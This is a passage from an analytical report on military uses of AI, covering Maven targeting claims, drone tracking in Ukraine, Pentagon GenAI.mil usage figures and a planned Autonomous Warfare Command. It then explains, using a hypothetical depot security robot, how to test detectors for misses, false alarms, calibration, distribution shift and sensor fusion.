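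It is harder to establish what Maven contributed to each strike. Officials variously credit it with processing, identifying and "enabling", which are very different contributions. An air base that has been on a target list for ten years needs no image recognition, although a planner may still open Maven to see it on a map. A strike on a missile launcher that moved an hour ago could depend entirely on Maven marking it with a yellow box. The published totals count both kinds of strike together. They also don't show how many targets were wrong, and the Pentagon is investigating a strike on a school in Minab.

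The claims about speed have a similar problem. Stanley told Congress that the software had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Later in the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. Montgomery said the turnaround for the next strike could be under four hours. These claims could all be true if the seconds refer to one step in the software and the hours refer to the whole process. Someone comparing such systems needs to know when each measurement started and ended.

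Language models also had some part in the campaign. A Bloomberg story published by NDTV reports that the Pentagon used tools from the AI company Anthropic in its Iran operations, while CBS's sources said only that this was likely. The Pentagon has not explained exactly how it used them. One clue is the official claim that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading them all would take 25,000 people working eight-hour days, so people cannot be reading most of the originals. If a summary omits the sentence identifying a lorry as an ambulance, an officer who reads only the summary has no reason to look for it.

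The US military very likely used Maven for targeting on a very large scale. The exact number of targets, the time saved and the claim that a person decided on every strike are all based on official statements.

### Where software steers the weapon

Maven's output goes to a person. On the weapon itself, a learned system can have a control role, if only for a few seconds.

Ukraine uses attack drones that can keep tracking a target after they lose their radio link. The pilot flies the drone using its live video and marks a vehicle. The software then finds the same vehicle in each new frame and adjusts the flight to keep it in the centre. If jamming cuts the link, the pilot loses the video, but the attack continues because the tracking software uses only the drone's own camera and computer.

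Suppose such a drone flies at 25 metres a second and loses its link 500 metres from the vehicle. For the next 20 seconds nobody can cancel the attack, even if a bus pulls up alongside or the tracker switches from the marked vehicle to a similar one next to it. The American directive could still class the drone as semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. But the AI has a control role, because the attack goes ahead if nobody touches the controls. This is compatible with CSIS's finding that nobody has fielded full autonomy on Ukrainian drones, since the tracker only follows a target that a person picked.

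The drone's behaviour after it loses sight of the vehicle therefore matters more than its label. If it crashes or flies home, theSELECTION of target stays with the pilot, but if it searches for another vehicle, it chooses its own target. A software update could switch a drone between these behaviours without changing its appearance.

The American military wants to copy Ukraine's methods. Stanley praised Ukraine, which makes millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000, and described Swarm Forge, an American programme that is testing semi-autonomous swarms. But production figures do not show how many drones can track a target by themselves, and a cheap drone with a human pilot needs no learned system.

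Automated air defence is much older, and much of it does not use learned systems. For decades, guns that protect warships have been able to fire at incoming missiles without a separate human decision, using programmed criteria such as speed and heading. These weapons also have a control role. A learned system may be used at an earlier step, for example to tell a drone from a bird.

The main argument for automation in defence networks is speed. Aaron McLean, a CBS News analyst, says that when hundreds of drones and missiles are fired at Israel within a few hours, no human team can decide in real time which to intercept and with what. He says AI makes those decisions, but doesn't distinguish learned from programmed software or specify whether an operator approves each launch. His argument is strongest for ballistic missiles, since few harmless objects move that fast towards a city. A slow drone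 is easier to confuse with a bird or a light aircraft, and a person usually has more time to look.

### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

Most Pentagon staff who use AI use it for office work. GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, gives soldiers, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models. The department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* describes the ChatGPT version as a tool for planning, policy, logistics and administrative documents.

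Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that such a tool could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, notes that the quality of the work remains unproven. Michael counted 80,000 users of commercial AI tools in December and 1.5 million by June. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reports almost 1.7 million in early July. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*, reports that an official still put the total at 1.7 million on 22 September and said that about half a million people used the tools heavily. Growth apparently almost stopped over the summer.

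Some of the counts contradict each other. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported on 24 September a weekly figure larger than the all-time total officials had given two days earlier. The department announced over 1.3 million users on 1 May, but Stanley's statement two weeks later put the number at over 1.2 million, although a count of everyone who has ever logged in cannot fall. The announcement also gave the number of agents as "hundreds of thousands", while the statement gave 60,000. Old data or different definitions could explain these discrepancies. Miscounting the users of an office tool does little harm, but Stanley's statement is also the source for the figure of 13,000 targets.

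The 1.3 million figure comes from the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which announced deals with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection, SpaceX and Oracle. The morning release named seven, and the department added Oracle later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon, is not on the list, although CBS reported in the spring that its Claude was still the only large AI model running on the department's classified systems.

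The agreements cover Impact Level 6, which holds information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, which supports highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The department wants the models to combine data, improve commanders' picture of a situation and help them decide, which would give the models an advisory role at most. But the announcement names no models, prices or delivery dates. In September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, still described spreading such models to the secret and top-secret networks as a future step. The eight agreements are therefore evidence of intent, much like a Chinese tender for a humanoid.

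### Telling an office tool from a system on which force depends

Office tools can run on secret networks and dangerous ones on unclassified networks, because a security level describes who may read the data, not what happens if the output is wrong. A model on a secret network may only format travel requests, whereas Stanley reports that agents on GenAI.mil give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". Such an office tool is advising on the use of force if a planner asks it whether a bridge is a lawful target and follows the answer.

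American civilian agencies use a definition that comes closer. GAO reports that they treat AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, human safety. This works well for a single system, but in a chain of five, each owner can argue that their system was only one basis among several, even if the five together determined the decision.

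A more reliable method is to follow one wrong output forward. If it went uncorrected, would anyone fire at something else, fire a different weapon or fail to fire? The answers can be surprising:

- A wrong figure in a draft budget changes no strike this week. It is an office error, even if it is expensive.
- A wrong count in the munitions inventory could lead Maven to propose a heavier bomb because the lighter ones appear to have run out. People near the target would then depend on a stock-keeping program.
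- A wrong word in a summary of intercepted messages could turn a delivery van into a military vehicle. A targeting officer who never sees the messages can't correct it.

An AI system's role can change without any change to its software. At the depot, a chatbot that drafts the guards' rota is an office tool as long as the robot only sends alerts. Once the robot can block people, the rota determines whether someone is there to order it to stop.

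### European and Chinese command systems

NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. According to Stanley, the American military's European Command built Maven into a new command system that replaces its older shared map of operations. If NATO and the Americans rely on the same detectors, both may repeat the same mistake, so agreement between their headquarters is weaker evidence than it looks. The United States, NATO and the European Union use a separate platform, Sky Blue, to coordinate aid and training for Ukraine, which is mostly office work. Ukraine's Delta is a European system that did not start from Maven.

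The Chinese records that Reuters reviewed mainly concern humanoid robots and their training data, so they reveal little about how Chinese commanders choose targets. Stanley cites estimates that the Chinese state has invested $150–300 billion or more in the energy and computing behind AI, but this figure comes from a rival asking for money, and data centres can serve civilian users such as banks as well as military command posts. A tender, an exercise report or a manual for a named command system would be more useful, because each could show whether the software reports, recommends or acts.

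### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the American military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services. In July, Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The new command would go further by bringing the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters.

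The command does not exist yet, and a new combatant command requires legislation. A team called Project Agincourt has about a year to set it up. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo of 30 November with these dates:

- By 4 December 2026, the team sends guidance to the forces and directs the services on career fields for robotics.
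- By 31 December, it consults Congress on the command's powers, including the power to buy equipment.
- By 7 January 2027, the Pentagon nominates a commander.
- By 1 October 2027, the command reaches initial operational capability, which means that it can begin some of its work.

The memo says that if Congress does not pass a law in time, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Some version of the headquarters could therefore start work without the full powers Hegseth wants.

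The command's name is a poor guide to what its weapons will do. Its mission in the memo is to build and sustain cost-effective "unmanned capabilities", but a person can pilot an unmanned boat or aircraft by radio. The deadlines cover staff, legal powers and a commander, not which decisions the machines may make by themselves, so the command could meet every deadline with a fleet that people steer remotely.

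## Testing whether the system recognises what it must

Public accounts of humanoid robots and defence networks contain few error rates, so the depot's owner has to measure how often the detector is wrong. The test has five steps: define the categories, collect test cases at the site, measure misses and false alarms separately, check whether the detector's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and repeat the measurements under different conditions.

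### Defining the categories

Permission doesn't show in a picture, so the owner has to replace "intruder" with things that do, such as a person without a visible badge, a person climbing the fence, or anyone in the ammunition store after ten at night. Checking for badges would flag a contractor who left his in the car and could miss an intruder wearing a stolen one. The owner therefore needs to measure how often the detector recognises a missing badge, and separately how often a missing badge means an intruder. More training can improve only the detector's recognition.

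Two guards can test the definitions by labelling the same 200 clips independently. If they disagree on 20, a tenth of the labels are doubtful, and a measured accuracy of 97% means little. Published test sets have this problem too. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), which compares detectors of small drones in thermal images, reports inconsistent labels on duplicated frames and on-screen text that hid some targets.

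### Collecting test cases at the site

Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so a random split of the footage puts near-copies of the training images into the test. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested software that looks for missing people from small drones. They found that 66 of the 103 test images in one release of a standard mountain-search dataset were exact copies of training images. In a set of thermal images, all 39 recordings had frames on both sides of the published split. When they tested their own small detector on recordings kept entirely out of training, it found 12.3% of the people instead of 32.7%. The comparison is rough because they had to infer where each recording began and had tuned one setting on some of the test frames. The depot's owner can reduce the problem by testing on days and people that the training footage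 did not include.

Ten real intruders a month are too few to measure a detection rate, and nobody knows how many others got through unseen, so colleagues have to play intruders. If the detector catches 19 of 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%. If it catches 95 of 100, the range narrows to about 89% to 98%. There are plenty of harmless people, but most of them come back every day. One contractor in an odd coat could cause 20 false alarms in a month, so the owner should count the people wrongly flagged as well as the false alarms.

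The actors should also behave like careful intruders, who may stay still. In drone footage from 117 metres up, Venkat and Anjali found that a standard detector, YOLO11n, had a walking person among its 16 most likely candidates in up to 92% of frames. For a person in earth-coloured clothes who stayed still, the figure was no higher than 7.5% with either of their detectors. They filmed only a few clips, but a test in which everyone walks would not reveal such a weakness.

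### Counting misses and false alarms separately

A single accuracy figure is almost useless when the target is rare. A depot detector that never raised an alert would correctly classify 9,990 of the 10,000 people who pass each month, so it would be 99.9% accurate while missing all 10 intruders. The owner needs both the detection rate, which is the share of intruders the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless people it flags.

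Suppose the tests give a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector then flags, on average, 9.5 of the 10 intruders and 99.9 of the 9,990 harmless people. The guards therefore get about 109 alerts a month, of which about 9% are for actual intruders.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any numbers. Write *b* for the base rate (the share of intruders among everyone who passes), *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Among *N* people there are *Nb* intruders, who cause *Nbd* correct alerts, and *N*(1 − *b*) harmless people, who cause *N*(1 − *b*)*f* false ones. The share of alerts that are right is the number of correct alerts divided by the total, and *N* cancels out:

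P(intruder | alert) = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

For the depot this is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.087. The result depends heavily on how rare intruders are, even though the detector stays the same:

| Intruders per 10,000 people | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 8.7% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |

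If the detector caught every intruder, the share of correct alerts would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 49%. The owner can cut false alarms by raising the alert threshold, but the detector will then miss more intruders, so a maker should quote the detection and false-alarm rates at the same threshold.

Whether these results are good enough depends on the robot's role. A hundred false alerts a month is about three a day, which a guardroom can handle. But if the robot blocks people, it stops a hundred colleagues a month to stop nine or ten intruders.

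A false-alarm rate per frame can also count the same object many times. At places that were not in its training images, YOLO11n found 45.1% of the people in Venkat and Anjali's mountain images, with 0.87 false alarms per frame. At one frame a second, that would be over 3,000 false alarms an hour, although many would come from the same few rocks. Many research papers give neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that recognises targets in radar images, notes that recent work mostly reports accuracy or average precision. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, and average precision averages it over detection rates from low to high. Average precision is useful for comparing detectors on the same images, but the owner will run the detector at one threshold. Precision also depends on how common the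 targets are, so a high score on a test set full of military vehicles doesn't carry over to a road where they are rare.

### Checking the stated confidence

Detectors often attach a score such as 0.9 to an alert, and a guard will naturally read it as a 90% chance that the alert is right. If about 90 of every 100 alerts with that score are right, the detector is calibrated at that score. To check, the owner sorts the test alerts into bands by score and works out the share that are right in each band.

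The test needs a realistic share of intruders. Suppose the maker calibrated the detector on a set in which half the people were intruders. A reading of 90% then means that the picture raised the odds of an intruder from even to 9 to 1, a factor of nine. At the depot the odds start at 10 to 9,990, so the same picture raises them to 90 to 9,990, a chance of about 0.9%. A guard who believes the 90% reading overestimates the chance by a factor of about a hundred, although the detector works exactly as it did for its maker.

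A score can also mean something different in a new place. Venkat and Anjali set YOLO11n's alert threshold at one location to give a chosen number of false alarms per frame, then kept the same threshold at other locations, where the detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended. They did not test calibration directly, but a difference this large is a reason not to trust the scores at a new site.

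The detector should also be able to decline to answer, and good recognition doesn't guarantee this. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) tested five openly available vision-language models on images of battlefield first aid. The model that recognised treatments best, at 85%, scored only 26% on questions it should have declined. Another model scored 74% on recognition but 93% on declining. For a system that reports to a busy officer, the more cautious model may well be the better choice.

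The depot's owner could copy a check from the same tests, in which the testers swapped in images of a different treatment. Four models then scored below the 20% expected from guessing, so they had evidently been using the pictures. The fifth still scored 33%, which suggests that it got some answers from the wording of the question alone.

### Repeating the test under changed conditions

Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which it is used, can be large even within one war. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose image classifier on 289 pictures of vehicles cropped from three videos of the war in Ukraine. The classifier was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third. The paper links the differences to video quality. An average over the three videos would have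 hidden the failure, so the owner should record results separately for night, rain and each camera.

Alblas and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO also tried to automate the search for patterns in the errors. Their software grouped test images by surroundings, and a language model described each group. The method picked out artificial disturbances they had added to photographs of dogs. With military vehicles, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, so for now a person has to go through the errors.

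It is best to test a detector by changing one condition at a time. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) criticises existing aerial benchmarks because they can't separate the causes of a failure. If a detector does worse in another country, the cause could be the roads, the season or the camera.

To isolate the effect of weather, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, covered pictures of 18 types of military vehicle with grey marks that imitated rain, snow or fence-like bars. They raised the covered share from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. With about 80% covered, one model had lost 21.6 percentage points of accuracy with bars, which leave whole parts of a vehicle visible, and 60.2 points with rain, which breaks up all of it.

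The same experiments show how accuracy on clear images can mislead a buyer. Extra training on vehicle pictures raised another model's accuracy on clear images from 55.6% to 88.0%, but its average accuracy across all levels of snow rose only from about 30% to 32%. These snow figures are calculated from the model's robustness score, which is its average accuracy in snow divided by its accuracy on clear images, and which fell from 54% to 36%. Real snow may affect the model differently from the grey dots used in the tests, but a buyer who tests only in clear weather could badly overestimate the system's accuracy in snow.

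**Terrain.** In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find cars in overhead images of New Zealand and tested them on images of Utah. One detector, YOLOv8, scored an average precision of 62.9 out of 100. Training it on artificial images of Utah raised the score to 75.4. To generate those images, they used real ones labelled only by whether they contained a car. Ready-made detectors that accept any object name scored below 18. The cars were civilian, but part of the work came from the US Army's research laboratory, and the method suits a military with many images of a region but little time to label them.

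Local data probably matters more than the choice of model. In *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios*, Silva, Remer and colleagues (2026) used 84,835 images of vehicles in Brazil and found that moving between surveillance footage and other pictures reduced performance more than switching models did. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available detectors on small or partly hidden military vehicles and also concludes that training on images from the intended setting is still crucial.

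The owner should test the detector from the height and distance at which it will work, because the viewing angle changes which features are visible. A tank seen from the ground shows its wheels and the side of its turret, while a drone overhead sees mostly its roof. In the depot, a camera in the robot's head sees faces and badges that a ceiling camera may miss. The owner should also test the detector while the robot is walking, because the picture shakes.

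In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They then tested it on seven of those types, using 190 pictures of vehicles without camouflage and 303 real pictures of camouflaged ones. Its mean average precision, which averages over vehicle types and over stricter and looser standards for locating them, fell from 86.6 on the first set to 56.8 on the second. Branches and netting lowered the score most.

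Most of the camouflaged vehicles were close to the camera and easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling the types apart. Confusing two types can be worse than missing a vehicle. The types included the German Leopard 2 and the Russian T-90, which are on opposite sides in Ukraine, though the scores don't show how often the detector confused those two.

Adding computer-generated camouflage to the training pictures raised the score to 69.9, which recovered less than half of the loss. Simply drawing black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6. Stein and colleagues used one detector and a small set of pictures from the web, all taken near the ground, so the figures may not hold for drones. But they were right to train on artificial camouflage and test on real camouflage.

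*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) notes that armies have long used dummy tanks and mock airbases. If an enemy puts out nine good dummies for every real launcher, nine out of ten objects that the software identifies as launchers will be dummies, even if it recognises the shape of a launcher perfectly. Retraining it on more pictures of launchers won't help.

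*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) describes a good way to test disguises, using a simulated defence against drones in which language models direct the defenders. The experimenters added birds and civilian drones, then reran the same episodes with the intruding drones disguised as birds. They kept the starting positions the same so they could compare the runs directly. The depot's owner could do this cheaply by having the same colleague walk the same route twice, once in ordinary clothes and once in a delivery company's jacket. Tampering with the camera or its images needs separate security tests.

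Detectors can also fail when conditions haven't changed and nobody is trying to fool them. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, the detectors missed more than half of the drones even in footage from the same collections as their training data, and they consistently mistook aircraft for drones.

### What is known about Maven's accuracy

In 2024 the press reported that Maven had identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. Its training data came largely from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. These figures are out of date, because Maven's software has since changed a great deal, and they don't separate misses from false alarms.

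*GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page from NGA, the American agency that supplies Maven's image recognition, lists among the agency's achievements models that "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". The claim may be true, since recognition software has improved quickly, but the page gives no figures with it. A buyer would need to know which objects and terrain the agency tested, and how much time the human analysts had.

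### Recognising an object and judging a person

Whether a person is a lawful target depends on what they are doing and why, which can change within seconds, whereas a tank remains a tank whatever its crew is doing. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He may lose his protection from attack during the theft if he is stealing them to help the enemy, but he keeps it if he wants to sell them for his own profit, even though a camera would record the same scene in both cases.

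Surrender is just as hard to define. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a weapon and raising his hands can look like one about to shoulder it and fire. Governments also disagree about what a white flag means. France and Belgium take it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a wish to negotiate. A tester labelling such a scene would have no agreed right answer.

An autonomous weapon strikes whatever matches a general description that people set in advance, such as a shape or a heat signature. The ICRC argues that no such description can cover all the ways in which a person may be wounded, surrendering or a civilian, and that the user can't judge this either, because he switches the weapon on without knowing whom it will encounter. It therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC repeated this demand in August in its *Working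 Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), because the draft before governments contains no such ban, but it supports the draft's requirement for tests in realistic and variable surroundings.

This argument rests on law and examples, not measurements. Tests could refute the claim that a machine can't reliably interpret context, and the claim applies better to a weapon that matches heat signatures than to a model that can describe a whole scene. But the results on battlefield first aid give little reason to trust the newer models yet, at least the openly available ones. People who favour these systems are also cautious. One official told Defense One (2025) that he was very confident in his staff's ability to train the models, but added that telling combatants from non-combatants takes "layers" and corroboration.

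A machine should be compared with real soldiers, and the ICRC concedes that people find these judgements difficult. The usual argument for the machine is that soldiers make terrible mistakes too, whereas a machine doesn't get tired, frightened or angry, and can wait for a clearer sign where a soldier would shoot to save his own life, because losing a robot matters less. The evidence for this argument is even thinner. Testing it would take an experiment in which exhausted soldiers and a machine judged the same staged scenes, and testers counted the surrendering people each would have shot and the attackers each would have spared. None of the tests described here did this. The old Maven comparison, in which humans did better than the machine, involved objects.

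Reducing a machine's errors would not fully address the ICRC's point about timing. According to The Straits Times, an article in the Chinese military's newspaper in July 2025 discussed how robots might get permission to fire on a living target that a human had verified. If the target drops his rifle after the human has looked, the verification is out of date, and only the robot is in a position to detect the change. Tests of such a system should therefore include people whose status changes after approval.

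The depot's owner can stage milder versions of these scenes: a contractor collapsed in a corridor, a visitor frozen with raised hands, and a soldier running at the robot because he needs help. All three people may lack a visible badge, so a detector trained to spot missing badges could flag them all. If it does, the robot should keep its distance and call a guard instead of blocking their way.

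## Working out what additional sensors add

The depot's detector flags about a hundred harmless people a month. The owner could train it further, or add a second sensor and alert the guards only when both agree. How much the second sensor helps depends on how often it is wrong about the same people as the camera.

### A second sensor at the depot

Suppose the new sensor is as good as the camera, flagging 95% of intruders and 1% of harmless people, and the guards are alerted only when both sensors flag someone. If the two make mistakes independently, the new sensor flags only 1% of the people the camera wrongly flags, so false alerts fall from about 100 a month to about 1. Detections also fall, from 95% of intruders to about 90% (0.95 × 0.95).

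The gain is much smaller if the new sensor is wrong in half the cases where the camera is wrong, perhaps because a winter coat hides the badge from both. Requiring both sensors to agree then leaves about 50 false alerts. The owner could instead send an alert when either sensor flags someone. If their errors are independent, this catches almost every intruder but produces about 200 false alerts.

| Rule | Errors | Intruders detected, of 10 | False alerts a month | Share of alerts that are right |
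|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Both must agree | independent | 9.0 | 1 | 90% |
| Both must agree | half shared | 9.3 | 50 | 16% |
| Either is enough | independent | almost 10 | 199 | 5% |
| Either is enough | half shared | 9.8 | 150 | 6% |

The correlation between the two sensors' false alarms, ρ, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If both sensors have the false-alarm rate *f*, the share of harmless people whom both flag is

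*f*² + ρ*f*(1 − *f*)

When *f* is 1%, the *f*² term gives the one false alert a month, and the term with ρ can add far more. A correlation of 0.5 brings the total to about 50 a month, and a correlation of 0.05 brings it to about six.

Learned systems can make strongly correlated errors. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained image classifiers with different data, network designs and starting weights. Even the most dissimilar networks had an error correlation close to 0.6, which would leave about 60 false alerts at the depot. Giving the networks different "sensors", imitated with flat views of three-dimensional digits, lowered the correlation further, but not enough to treat the errors as independent. These were toy problems, so the 0.6 figure may not apply to a depot, but the results are a good reason not to assume that two detectors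 are independent just because they come from different makers.

The owner can easily check whether the two sensors make independent errors by running both for a month, then counting how many of the hundred or so people the camera wrongly flagged were also flagged by the new sensor. If the count is one or two, the errors are close to independent. If it is 50, the new sensor can rule out only half of the camera's false alarms.

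A supplier may also assume that sensors are independent so that it can test fewer people. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that a pair of sensors wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 people, a tester must test about 30,000 harmless people without a false alert. Under the formula that Gottschalk and colleagues give for independent systems, the tester would only need to show that each sensor's false-alert rate is below 1%, which takes about 370 people per sensor. Without evidence of independence, these separate tests provide very little information about how often both sensors are wrong together.

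### What each sensor measures and where it fails

The new sensor should fail for different reasons from the camera, but it also has to measure something relevant. A thermal camera can find a person in the dark, but it may not show whether he is wearing a badge, because a badge soon reaches about the same temperature as the coat under it. A radio reader that checks the badge's chip would be more useful for that, though it would accept a stolen badge.

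Cameras give the most detail for identifying objects, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026). But an ordinary camera shows distance only indirectly, and glare, fog or a raindrop on the lens can spoil the picture.

Depth cameras and laser scanners (lidar) measure distance. Lidar typically times how long a pulse of light takes to return, so it works at night and can give a robot the exact shape of a staircase. Fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses, dark surfaces absorb them, and nearby lidars can add false points. *Humanoid Occupancy* (2025) reports that early humanoids relied mainly on ordinary cameras, and that developers added depth cameras and lidar because ordinary cameras had a short range and measured depth poorly.

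Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, so darkness and smoke affect them less than they affect visible-light cameras. They lose contrast when a person and the background are about equally warm, and very hot objects can saturate the image.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance, speed and direction of whatever reflects them. Darkness doesn't affect it, and bad weather affects it only slightly. *OmniVLA* (2025), a paper on robots with several sensors, points out that some radars can also locate objects behind cardboard or clothing. But reflective surroundings can bounce the waves around and create "ghost" targets, so radar works less well in a depot full of steel containers.

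Microphones can pick up breaking glass around a corner. A robot with several can locate a sound and isolate one person's voice in a noisy room, a skill that *Humanoid Factors* (2026) describes as important for humanoids. Loud machinery can drown out other sounds, and an intruder may make no noise.

Radio receivers detect transmissions, such as those between a drone and its pilot. In *DroneShield-AI* (2026), a learned system for detecting drones missed 13 of the 1,776 short recordings that contained one (0.7%) and raised false alarms on 14 of the 384 that did not (3.6%). That false-alarm rate would be a nuisance at a site where drones are rare. A receiver also cannot detect a drone that follows a stored route without transmitting.

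Touch and force sensors register contact, pressure and slipping, which a camera often can't show because the hand blocks its view. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) gives the example of a person who unlocks a door in the dark by feel. In *PolyUMI* (2026), Hayes, Krohn and colleagues experimented with a handheld gripper and found that touch and contact sounds revealed information about objects that vision had missed. But these sensors need contact, so they can't warn a robot in a corridor before it bumps into someone.

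Motion sensors inside the robot measure its acceleration and rotation, which it needs for balance both in the dark and in daylight, but small errors in these measurements build up. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 m/s² too high and nothing corrects it, the robot's estimate of its position is off by 18 metres after a minute (½ × 0.01 × 60²). The robot therefore has to correct this estimate regularly with a camera or lidar, and a fault in either can also make the estimate wrong.

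### How fusion works

Fusion software first has to match readings by time. Possenti and colleagues released a program that damages recorded sensor data in 94 ways, one of which delays camera and lidar data by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 1.2 metres in 0.8 seconds, so the software may report two people instead of one, or treat the readings as conflicting and report nobody.

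The software then has to match the sensors' readings in space by converting them all to the same coordinates. If a knock turns the thermal camera by two degrees, a person 20 metres away appears about 70 centimetres to one side of their true position. On a humanoid, the software also needs to know the neck's angle when each picture was taken, because the head moves separately from the body. Almost all methods for combining colour and thermal images assume perfect or nearly perfect alignment, according to *Thermal-Only Crowd Counting with Deployment-Time Privacy Protection* (2026).

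The third step is to combine the readings, which engineers can do at three stages. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) distinguishes them:

- Early fusion feeds the raw data from all sensors into one network. A faint shape and a faint patch of heat can then add up to a detection, but the alignment has to be good.
- Middle fusion lets a separate network process each sensor's data first, then merges the features they have extracted.
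- Late fusion lets each sensor reach its own verdict and combines the verdicts. The depot's rule that both must agree is late fusion.

Late fusion loses faint evidence, but it lets a guard see which sensor raised the alert, and the owner can test each sensor separately. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) similarly favours separate channels in self-driving cars, each able to drive the car on its own. If a single channel needs camera, radar and lidar, mud on one lens can disable the whole channel, even though the sensors' fields of view overlap.

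More elaborate ways of weighting the sensors' outputs don't necessarily help. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested a method in which each sensor's network also estimates the strength of its evidence, and sensors with stronger evidence count for more. For recognising drones from video, sound and radio, this was no better than averaging the three probabilities. The method also assumes that each sensor's evidence is independent of the others', which is roughly true of video, sound and radio but less so of colour and infrared images of the same scene.

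Finally, the software needs a rule for when a sensor stops sending data. If the depot's new sensor fails and the software treats the missing data as "no intruder", the rule that both sensors must agree will suppress every alert, even though the camera still works. The software has to distinguish "no intruder" from "no data", and rely on the camera alone when the new sensor sends no data. The guards should know when this happens, because they will go back to about a hundred false alerts a month.

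A frozen sensor is harder to notice than a dead one because it keeps sending its last good image, so Possenti and colleagues recommend checking timestamps and the order of frames. They also list faults that affect several sensors at once. A software fault may delay or corrupt data before fusion, and a shifted mounting can misalign two sensors while each still appears to work. Faults can also combine, as when a cracked lens lets moisture in. Two sensors that share a clock, power supply or bracket are therefore open to common-cause failure, in which one cause makes supposedly independent parts fail together.

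### Tests with damaged and missing sensors

Even a brief loss of camera images can make a robot fail at its task. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a real two-armed robot on six tasks, such as folding a towel and closing a zip. The robot received images from three cameras, the currents in its motors and a written instruction. To simulate interruptions, the experimenters blanked out all the camera images with a 10% probability each time the robot planned its next few movements. With ordinary training, the robot succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts when the cameras worked throughout and in 2 of 30 when they were interrupted.

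The experimenters then trained a version of the network by repeatedly removing whichever input it was relying on most and penalising it for depending too heavily on one. This version succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts both with and without the interruptions. However, it failed to close the zip in all five attempts with working cameras, whereas the ordinary version managed three. A version trained by removing inputs at random, without the penalty, succeeded in only 4 of 30 attempts even when the cameras worked. Five attempts per task are too few to compare single tasks, but a fall from 14 successes to 2 is unlikely to be chance.

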